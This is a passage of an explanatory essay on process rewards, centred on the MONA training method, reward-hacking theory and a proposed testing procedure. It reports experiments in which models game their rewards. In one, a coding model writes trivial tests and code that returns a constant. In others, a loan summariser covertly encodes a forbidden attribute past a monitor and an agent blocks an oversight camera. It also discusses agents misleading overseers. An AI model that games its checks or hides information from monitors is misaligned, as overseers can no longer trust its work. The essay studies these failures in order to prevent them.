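Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned Karnofsky's version into an algorithm called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, has confirmed that it is the idea Byrnes described, and traces it to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner chooses each action for its immediate reward plus everything it expects to earn afterwards:

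$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \Big)$$

Myopic optimisation drops the sum and keeps only r(sᵢ, a). By itself, this would make many learners useless, because the early steps of a task often earn nothing. MONA therefore adds an approval reward:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \big)$$

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval reward, an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The learner can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's forecasts instead of from the results of earlier attempts.

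An approval reward reflects how useful an overseer expects a step to be, which differs from whether the step is correct. The judge who gave full marks to a restated maths problem checked only whether the step was true. An overseer who forecasts usefulness should prefer the sound step to the restatement. A chess coach who estimates how much a move helped, without having seen the rest of the game, is giving approval in this sense.

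The robot-training method TAMER also ignored later scores, on the grounds that trainers already consider the future when they give a score. Its designers wanted faster learning, whereas Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an undesired strategy needs at least two steps that achieve little separately. For example, a coding model might write its own tests and then write code to pass them. The numbers below are invented.

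| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Expected reward for the code | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

A learner that maximises the sum of the step rewards will write trivial tests, although the overseer scored them lower. Under MONA, the reward for the code doesn't affect how the model learns to write tests, so it learns to write thorough ones, which score 0.9 rather than 0.8. Both methods use the same step rewards, but they differ in whether rewards for later steps reinforce earlier ones.

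The term "process supervision" has blurred this difference because its meaning has changed. David Lindner, who also co-wrote the paper, told Filan (2025) on the AXRP podcast that some people had used the term for what is now called MONA. It has since come to mean step rewards whose sum the learner maximises, and maximising that sum would produce trivial tests in this example.

### Which incentives remain?

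Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument as a theorem about control incentives. In their diagram, an arrow runs from each quantity to everything it directly influences. An agent has a control incentive over something if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward counts towards an action. Because the action affects those rewards through the situations that follow it, the agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count towards an action, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the situation that determines them, but nothing further ahead.

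So the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, but it gains nothing from a step that prepares for a later deception unless the overseer approves of that step itself.

The proof follows directly from the diagram, so the theorem applies only if the diagram is accurate. If the overseer waits to see what a step leads to before approving it, the diagram gains a path from the action, through its consequences, to the approval, and the agent again has an incentive to control those consequences. The approval therefore must not depend on observed consequences.

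The rule excludes some of the best methods for assigning credit. Counts of successful continuations depend on what happens after the step, and so do progress scores trained on those counts. If the approval exactly equaled the agent's expected return after each step, MONA would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning. An accurate measure of credit can therefore be a poor approval reward, because it also credits steps towards a hack.

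The overseer can still think hard about the future, for example by reading the agent's explanation or commissioning research. Farquhar and colleagues list several sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how much the step would help them finish the task themselves | Misses steps that only the agent could build on |
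| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the step |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | The forecaster may foresee a reward from hacking and not mention the hacking |
| The overseer finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
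| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | The incentives are those of ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the overseer's own prediction of how useful the step will be, the second row, to be the right choice in many cases.

### Can the learner outperform its overseer?

A learner that can't learn from results might seem limited to copying its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it can do better. Suppose the approval is the value that an expert policy μ would achieve from the next situation. The total reward for a step is then the expert's action value:

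$$r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^\mu(s')\big] = Q^\mu(s,a)$$

By the policy improvement theorem, a learner that always picks the step with the highest Qᵘ does at least as well as the expert from every situation. If the expert is optimal, so is the learner. Action values are safe to use here because MONA only compares steps from the same situation and never adds the values up.

The two-room task from earlier shows both the gain and its limit. The expert enters room b, makes the worse move there and earns 0. It values entering b at 0 and entering c at 1/2, so a MONA learner enters c, where it makes the better move and earns 2/3. The learner beats the expert but misses the best plan, which is to enter b and earn 1. The expert undervalues b because it makes the worse move there.

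A designer can let the learner look several steps ahead before relying on approval. This usually makes the learner more capable and gives it more opportunity to hack, but Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample. One path earns +1, −10 and +100, and the other earns −1, +10 and −100. Without approval, a learner that looks one step ahead picks the first path and ends with 91. A learner that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9, picks the second path and ends with −91. The researchers couldn't find assumptions they were happy with that would guarantee MONA's safety, partly because a short-sighted learner can also stumble into a hack.

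### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks they designed to make multi-step hacking possible and easy to see.

In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't mention coverage. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers trained the model on 649 problems and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The model was already too good at such problems to improve much, so they told it that it was a bad programmer.

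After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training learned to cheat. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Because this code was shorter, the length penalty gave it a slightly higher reward than code that really sorted. Later the model wrote code that returned the same constant for every input. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but did much better on thorough held-out tests.

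Filan asked why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests anyway, since trivial tests can be correct. Lindner answered that the scoring model probably gave more comprehensive tests higher scores despite its instructions, and that the coding model didn't tend to write trivial ones. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. So the experiment shows that MONA removed the incentive to make the tests easy, but the thorough tests depended on how the scoring model graded them and what the coding model already tended to write.

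The loan task, which the researchers ran with five seeds, was about hidden information. The model summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The data contained a personal attribute that the model was supposed to ignore. This attribute always predicted the right decision, while the legitimate financial information predicted it 70% of the time. Since a right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a model that ignored the attribute could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of the attribute in the summary.

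The ordinary model scored well above 0.4 with almost no penalty from the monitor. When the researchers changed only the attribute in an application, the model's decisions changed too, so it must have been passing the attribute through the wording of its summaries. The MONA model reached roughly the 0.4 limit, and changing the attribute had no effect on its decisions.

The experiment is good evidence that rewards for a later step can create hidden signals in an earlier one, but it provides little evidence about the effect of penalising written reasoning. The monitor's penalty may not have taught the ordinary model to hide the attribute. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning the attribute earned a reward, and the model still passed the information covertly. The model had also tended not to mention the attribute even before training.

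The remaining task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. The agent can cheat by pushing one box in front of the camera and then putting both boxes in the hole. An honest solution that took 5 moves would earn 0.95, while a cheat that took 15 would earn 1.85.

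For the approval, the researchers used the value function of an expert that always stops after one box. They calculated it with the flawed reward, which is given for every box. Blocking the camera still received no extra approval, because this expert would never make use of the blocked camera. Agents trained with MONA learned to push in one box, while agents that optimised over enough moves learned to block the camera.

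MONA could also undo the cheating. When training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA taught it the intended behaviour in about as many steps as learning it from scratch. So MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the cheat.

### When approval is noisy or depends on results

Real overseers make mistakes, so Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the expert's values in Camera Dropbox. With noisier approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, but if it looked too far ahead, it began to block the camera. It usually behaved well over some range in between, which Lindner recalled as roughly 5 to 15 moves. Lindner was surprised by how little harm the noise did. But with very noisy approval, the agent cheated more than with no approval at all.

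Random errors are a fairly easy test, as Lindner acknowledges. They seldom consistently favour a particular hack. A human overseer might consistently overrate the kind of step that leads to one, though nobody knows how often that would happen.

Approval that depended on results did more damage. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The model in training never saw a reward from its own later steps, but it still learned to write more positive or negative summaries depending on the forbidden attribute, and the frozen copy responded to the tone. The summariser was therefore rewarded for covertly passing on the attribute, even though the frozen copy wasn't trying to cooperate.

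In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined how to construct the approval. Heath checked the DeepMind team's released results, without repeating the training, and confirmed that a neural-network agent blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of attempts after ordinary training and in none after MONA.

Heath then replaced the perfect expert with an overseer that had to learn. One model predicted the probability of intended behaviour after a move, and another predicted the probability of hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The best version never cheated, but it did the task properly in only 11.9% of attempts, compared with 99.9% under the perfect expert.

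That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath mostly tried a single seed per setting. An agent that can barely push a box has little chance of blocking a camera on purpose, so the absence of cheating could reflect a lack of skill. Training this kind of overseer to predict hacking also requires examples labelled as hacking, but MONA is meant for cases where people can't recognise it.

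### Can the overseer be fooled?

Since the agent is rewarded for approval, training will favour steps that look better than they are. Byrnes expects the explanations attached to proposals to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditor can't check them. He still considers this much less bad than manipulating the auditors into helping the AI escape. He also accepts Karnofsky's argument that a tendency to propose steps that look better than they are is not the kind that leads to humans losing control of the AI.

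A commenter on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post about the paper worried that an agent trained to use a computer would learn actions that impress its judges but accomplish nothing. Shah thought this unlikely for agents weaker than their overseers. If the overseer of a restaurant-booking agent wrongly approves a click on "Menu", the overseer can then approve going back, which is the next sensible step. The agent would be inefficient but not useless. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click. This would be a small exception to the rule against observing consequences, and it would prevent many silly mistakes.

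In 2020 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised the harder problem that an overseer can be fooled by an outcome they only imagine. In an example that Filan recalls, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves it because they imagine the finished book selling well. They don't realise that the book will be propaganda.

Filan points out that knowing more can make an overseer less safe. Suppose a step prepares for a hack. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward has no reason to approve the step, and one who foresees both the reward and the hack will reject it. The dangerous overseer foresees the reward but not how the agent will get it. For example, if an AI sets up a company with instructions to maximise profit, the overseer can correctly predict high profits without knowing how the company will make them.

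Lindner agrees that approval would fail in such cases, because the overseer is in effect rewarding the outcome in advance. He thinks a human who imagines a plan in detail is unlikely to predict its success that well and still miss what is wrong with it. He is less confident about prediction markets, where some traders might profit from knowing that a hack will work. The disagreement is hard to settle without experiments, and the noisy values in Camera Dropbox don't resemble this kind of error.

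### What happens inside a step

Calling a method "process-based" suggests that people can see the whole process. Byrnes objects that this is "almost a shell game", because each visible step is the outcome of hidden computation. An AI might print "Step 1 is to list the different technical approaches" after hours of thinking about something else.

Ought proposes keeping the hidden computation small. Byrnes finds this reassuring about safety but doubts that an AI restricted this way could do much useful work. Karnofsky proposes isolating the AI while it thinks, so that its thinking can't directly affect the world. But training still rewards whatever thinking produces a good proposal. Byrnes expects such thinking to include planning ahead, inventing new strategies and working out how the auditor will react, all of which an AI could also use to plan something harmful.

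Myopic training also doesn't guarantee a learner that cares only about the next step. An overseer's approval partly depends on what the overseer expects to happen later, so an AI that cares about later events may do well in audits. Training would then reinforce that concern as long as it led to actions the overseer approved of, much as the CoinRun agent learned to head for the end of the level because the coin was always there. Karnofsky considers this noticeably less likely to cause trouble than directly rewarding unintended results, while Byrnes considers it a massive unsolved problem. Farquhar and colleagues also admit that an agent might choose a single step that commits its future self to some goal of its own, although MONA gives it no incentive to do so.

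Even without hidden goals, an agent can hack its reward within one step. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA did nothing to discourage this, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to keep it from increasing the net reward. Telling users what they want to hear is another single-step hack that MONA can't prevent.

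Shorter steps are easier to check and give the agent less room for such tricks, but they also leave more of the planning to the overseer. Lindner would make each step as long as possible while keeping it too short for the agent to cause catastrophic harm or set up an irreversible plan. A developer who would normally let a research agent work for a day and then judge the result might instead stop it after an hour and judge its approach.

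### The strategies that nobody approves

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its point. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts initially took the move for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on wins could discover such a move, but one trained on human experts' approval probably would not. Silver and Sutton argue for grounded reward because it lets agents discover strategies of this kind.

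Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks less would be lost than the example suggests. Lee took the move seriously when he saw it, and commentators found it unusual but not absurd. People can make sense of some other surprising moves by looking about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts about 200. Filan suggests training a Go program with a good amateur's judgement as the approval and measuring how far it can surpass the amateur. Lindner expects that MONA could produce significantly superhuman systems, because people often recognise good ideas they wouldn't have had. His example is reading a student's research proposal and finding it excellent.

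Byrnes is much more pessimistic. He estimates that the loss of capability for very advanced AI would be very large and "potentially infinite", meaning that the system might be unable to do anything significant. For the AI systems of 2023, he thought the cost might be zero or even negative. His main reasons are about ordinary project work, where brilliant moves hardly come into it:

- **Context.** An AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel bolts. To reward this properly, the auditor has to tell it apart from perhaps a million similar proposals that wouldn't help. That may require redoing much of the project.
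- **Uncertainty.** An AI proposes buying a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about one of the rules. The auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure. Training therefore rewards questions that look informative to the auditor, which may not be the ones the AI needs answered.

Byrnes compares the AI to an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before it goes out and that only the boss's opinion of the draft will matter. Real employees care at least a little about whether the email works, while an AI trained this way cares about the email's effects only to the extent that the boss anticipated them.

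This argument depends on auditors judging steps without having followed the project closely. An overseer who worked alongside the AI would have more of the context, but this would take much more human time. Byrnes also based his estimate on a future AI that learns continually, roughly as a human brain does, and he warned that the estimate might not apply to language models. The experiments are also inconclusive. The tasks were small, and the researchers chose them because the measured reward was wrong, so avoiding the hack improved true performance. On a task with a reliable reward, MONA would not have had this advantage.

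For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to start with better monitoring and to correct rewards whenever they noticed hacking, rather than use MONA. They expected MONA to become worthwhile when AI systems could hack in ways that people couldn't detect or fix in time. They would use it earlier where even rare hidden failures were unacceptable. In such cases, they compared ordinary training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

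Shah's practical reason for waiting was that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, over one step or several. Coding models have since learned to cheat on their tasks without disclosing it, so that reason is now weaker.

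## Which tests should a process reward pass?

A process reward can be legitimate because it keeps the intended goal, credits steps accurately or creates acceptable incentives. Tests for these properties also have to account for training, since the solver changes as it learns and may find ways to raise its score without doing better work. In the five criteria that result, J is a policy's expected return by the intended goal, and J̃ is its expected return with the process reward included.

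1. Goal: any policy that maximises J̃ also maximises J.
2. Credit: a step's score matches its advantage for the intended goal, at least in sign and order, and the scores clearly separate the steps that the learner is likely to take.
3. Stability: this match holds for every policy that training passes through, including those that write very different solutions from the ones used to build the scorer.
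4. Influence: two steps that do the same work get the same score, however the learner words them and whatever it did earlier to affect the judge.
5. Authority: the people who set the target can recognise a good step (competence) and are entitled to decide what counts as good (standing).

Potential-based shaping and summed advantages meet the goal criterion by construction. Most learned scores have not been proven to meet it, so it matters how far an imperfect reward can be trusted.

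### How often is an imperfect reward safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy is an improvement under one and a deterioration under the other:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no two policies fit this description, the rewards are unhackable. This condition covers every improvement during training, while the goal criterion covers only the policies that training would ideally end with.

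In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot follows a fixed plan.

Even the better proxy can rank robots wrongly when their behavior is random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. On average, the proxy scores them 1 and 0.9, but their value to the owner is 1 and 1.9.

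Skalse and colleagues prove that proxy rewards are normally hackable. If the learner may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them ranks all policies as equal. For example, suppose a learner can flip a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst. Suppose also that some third policy is as good as a 60% chance of the best under the true reward, and as good as a 70% chance under the proxy. A 65% chance of the best is then better than the third policy under the true reward but worse under the proxy. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

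Language models sample their words at random, so almost no process reward will pass this test. Skalse and colleagues accept that the test is arguably too strict. It counts behaviour that a learner would be very unlikely to discover, and a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a less strict definition, which compares the trained policy with a base policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

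Suppose the robot starts out cleaning each room half the time, so the owner gets 1.5 points on average.

| Proxy pays for | Correlation with the owner's reward | Lowest true reward among the proxy's best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Attic and bedroom | 0.82 | 2 |
| Attic only | 0.58 | 1 |

Both proxies correlate with the goal, but only the attic-only proxy is hackable by this definition, because the robot can skip the other rooms without losing any reward. A positive correlation on the starting model's solutions is therefore not enough to show that a process reward is unhackable.

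Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much improvement a designer can count on:

$$g \ge \frac{\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

Here g is the new policy's gain over the base policy in true reward, and g̃ is its gain in the proxy, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's. If the robot learns to clean the attic every time and otherwise behaves as before, χ² is 1 and the formula guarantees the owner a gain of at least 0.28 points, while the actual gain is 0.5. If the robot also stops cleaning the other rooms, χ² is 7 and the bound is negative, so the formula does not guarantee any gain.

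A designer can subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy. In one of the paper's experiments, a chatbot's true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 after training on a proxy alone, but rose to 16.94 with a penalty based on χ². The researchers reported results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer may be unable to measure. Their "true" reward was also only an approximation, since it came from a larger reward model standing in for human preferences.

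### Why can an accurate reward still train a model badly?

People usually grade reward models by accuracy, or how often the model ranks two outputs correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy doesn't capture reward variance, which is how widely the scores differ among outputs the learner is likely to write.

The maths solver's first step is sound, a restatement or an error with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A judge who scores these steps 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 ranks every pair correctly, but the push on the sound step is only 0.0036, compared with 0.12 when the scores are the real success rates. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would fix this example, but it wouldn't help much if the judge had already used most of the scale on differences that never come up, such as the difference between a publishable proof and gibberish.

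Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. In their experiments, a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance improved a language model much more slowly than several proxies that ranked only about 60–66% of its outputs correctly. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of these proxies even worked better than the true reward. With longer training, though, the proxies stopped helping sooner and could start to do harm because they were less accurate.

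Variance also depends on the learner, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another. This is a good reason to judge a PRM by what happens to a solver trained on it, as *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) recommends, and not only by its accuracy on labelled steps.

Many step rewards amount to partial credit, which has a related problem: it can push a model toward half-right answers more strongly than toward fully right ones. Suppose a model satisfies both of two requirements 1% of the time and exactly one of them 30% of the time. If each requirement earns 0.5, the average reward is 0.16. The push toward half-right answers is then 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102, about twelve times the push toward fully right ones (0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084).

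Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that learning can stall around mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough. Wrongly scoring those answers as worthless can then speed up learning. When they trained a small Qwen model on pairs of formatting instructions, it sometimes learned only the easier instruction with partial credit, but both with an all-or-nothing reward. Both rewards tended to work when the two instructions were about equally easy at the start.

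### Does the score survive training?

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition problems, using only scores from a process reward model (PRM) as the reward. With the Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. With a Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

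The flat accuracy is not very informative by itself, because such a small solver might have failed at these problems under any reward. The rising scores are informative because the PRMs were giving nearly full marks to wrong or empty solutions.

To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers had the trained solver's solutions reworded without changing the maths. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained solver, so 43% of the gain came from wording. The rest may not have come from better reasoning either, since accuracy hardly changed. In an earlier test, rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed the scores given by a larger version of the same PRM. Testing whether wording affects the scores of existing solutions is therefore not enough, because training favours the wordings that raise the score.

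Results for one PRM don't carry over well to another. *EST-PRM* (2026) restructured 4,687 chains of reasoning in ways that should not change their labels and found that five PRMs each had a different main weakness.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) attributes some of this brittleness to developers usually training a PRM once and then freezing it. One remedy is to keep retraining it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a system that updates its scorer in every round, using the learner's latest outputs on examples with human feedback, and then scores the remaining examples. This helps with stability but requires human feedback throughout training.

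### Model judges with written rubrics

For essays or medical advice, developers often replace a learned score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. Most rubric judges mark whole answers, so their rewards are outcome rewards, but developers can also apply rubrics to individual steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a solver trained with step-level rubrics got 85.2% of its steps right on a 2025 competition, compared with 60.8% for the starting model, and that every right answer had fully correct working. However, another language model judged the steps, and the solver's 46.7% accuracy on a 30-problem competition amounts to only 14 right answers.

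Rubric-based rewards can fail because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric has gaps. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and checked the judge's marks against a panel of three stronger models from different companies. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

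With a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

A better judge didn't fix the rubric's flaws. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by about 1 point, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain, and very little was on errors it should avoid. The researchers ran each setting only once and didn't test whether changing the weights would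 help.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a simple method that makes it harder for a model to exploit particular criteria. It leaves out a random selection of them at each training step, and leaving out 30–50% worked best. However, this can't make up for criteria that were missing from the rubric to begin with.

### Who should set the target?

A grader's competence is partly measurable. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model on their panel with human medical and science graders, and found that the models agreed with them about as much as human graders agree with one another. This supports using such models to check whether an answer meets a criterion, but it doesn't establish that the criteria are the right ones.

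Standing is separate from skill. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a learner gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and its proxy reward puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patients' health. An accountant could measure that cost perfectly and still have no right to make the trade-off for the patients. Similarly, a doctor can tell whether a medical answer is complete, but patients should have some say in whether extra completeness is worth a much longer answer. In the experiment with medical rubrics, the criteria came from a collection that a program generated from reference answers, so it is hard to say who made that choice.

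Skalse and colleagues point out that even a reward for a narrow task is a proxy for people's broader values, and will almost always be hackable with respect to them. For example, an employer's right to decide what counts as a good sales email doesn't include the right to accept misleading ones on the customers' behalf.

A training run cannot establish whether someone has standing, but a developer can at least record who wrote the criteria, publish the criteria, and give the people affected a way to challenge them. A reward that fails these modest requirements may still be accurate.

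### Accuracy and independence conflict

The credit and stability criteria favour scores based on outcomes, because results can correct a mistaken judge. But the influence criterion favours scores that don't depend on outcomes, because a learner then gains nothing from manipulating a later evaluation. A process reward can't fully satisfy all three criteria when the learner can affect how its results are measured.

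Suppose a coding agent's work passes review 60% of the time, and two unusual steps would each raise that to 90%. One step reorganises the code and removes bugs. The other alters a log that the reviewer relies on, without changing the code. A score based on measured outcomes gives each step +0.3. An overseer who scores the steps in advance and sees no point in either gives each 0. Averaging the two scores gives each step +0.15, and any other weighting would also score the steps equally.

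*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) adds a judge's step score to credit from outcomes. Combining the signals like this doesn't remove the conflict. It helps only when the judge can tell the two steps apart. Otherwise, the developer needs an outcome measure that the agent can't affect.

Outcome-based scores are the better choice when the result arrives quickly and the learner cannot tamper with the measurement, as with a secure proof checker. They are also preferable when useful steps often look strange and a failed attempt does little harm. Scores that ignore outcomes, such as MONA's approval rewards, make more sense when the learner can influence its evaluators, when results take years, or when one undetected manipulation could do serious damage. These scores also require overseers who can understand the steps.

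A compromise is to use outcomes only to check the judge, not to reward the learner. This preserves most of the judge's independence from outcomes, provided the developer doesn't check too often. A developer who keeps replacing the judge until the measured results improve is still training on those results, but more slowly. Retraining the judge on new human feedback avoids this as long as the people giving the feedback haven't seen the results.

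### A testing procedure

The developer should write down the intended goal before training, and then run five tests.

1. **Random and shuffled scores.** Train the same model with real, random and shuffled step scores. If random scores work as well, the gain is little evidence for the scorer. If only shuffled ones do, the scorer knows something about whole attempts but not about which steps deserve the credit. Each version needs several runs. If results vary by about 5 points from run to run, eight runs of each leave a standard error of 2.5 points on the difference.
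2. **A second model family.** If the gain disappears, it may have come from habits peculiar to the first model. Another possibility is that the scorer doesn't separate the second model's steps, which the developer can check by measuring the spread of scores on them.
3. **A held-out outcome measure.** Choose a measure of success that the judge never sees, and don't use it to decide when to stop training. If the score and this measure both rise, the reward is serving the goal so far. If only the score rises, the solver is learning to satisfy the judge. In the medical experiment with the weak judge, performance on a separate benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the judge's own scores gave no reason to stop.
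4. **More optimisation.** Train for longer, use a larger solver and give the process reward more weight. A growing gap between the score and the held-out measure means that the reward is hackable, and the point where the gap opens shows roughly how much training it can bear. If no gap appears, the reward is safe only up to the pressure tested.
5. **New labels.** Have fresh judges label steps from the trained solver without seeing the scores. If they agree with the scorer less than they did before training, the scorer has failed on stability. If they still agree but the held-out measure has fallen, the target itself is wrong.

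The right length for the fourth test is hard to know. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus of 0.5 for answers containing self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. A test that ended at step 300 would have missed three of the six. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the rewarded habit was already correlated with good work early in training. That correlation also makes exploitation harder to notice.

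The new labels matter because a scorer's accuracy on old data can be misleading. One of Razin and colleagues' reward models correctly ranked 76% of output pairs from a standard dataset, but only 59% of pairs from the model it was about to train.

### The criteria applied to five kinds of reward

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists human annotation, estimates from sampled continuations and automated judging as the common sources of step labels. The table also includes approval rewards and penalties on written reasoning.

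| Process reward | Goal | Credit | Stability | Influence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human correctness labels | Summed labels can reward padding; they fit better if valid working is part of the goal | Measure correctness, not contribution | Poor if a frozen PRM replaces the people | A solver can earn marks for safe but empty steps | Competence is high in maths; standing depends on the use |
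| Outcome-estimated advantages | Kept if the estimates are exact and the learner maximises their sum | Best of the five, relative to the policy that finishes the attempts | Good with fresh continuations, weaker with a frozen model | Only as safe as the outcome measure | Rests with whoever defined the outcome |
| Approval rewards | Can miss plans that the overseer undervalues | As good as the overseer's forecasts | Depends on whether the overseer can follow new strategies | No gain from manipulating later scores, but the current step can still mislead | Matters most here, because no outcome corrects the overseer |
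| Model judges with written rubrics | Often lost if the rubric omits important flaws | Measure the listed features | Worsens with a weak judge, steadier with a strong one | Open to the judge's biases | Competence can be near human level; standing is often unclear |
| Penalties on written reasoning | Intended to change the goal, but may change only the text | Follow what the model writes, not what it does | Poor once the model stops stating its intentions | Easy to avoid by leaving words out | A judge can recognise a stated intention to cheat, but not a hidden one |

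The entries for human labels assume that a PRM does most of the scoring, because people can't label every step of a large training run. If people scored every step themselves, stability and influence would probably improve, though a person can be misled too.

Penalties on written reasoning also affect people who have no say in them. A developer may accept less candid reasoning in return for fewer visible attempts to cheat. Outside evaluators and users who read that reasoning to check the model lose some of their evidence, and they may not know that the developer accepted this.
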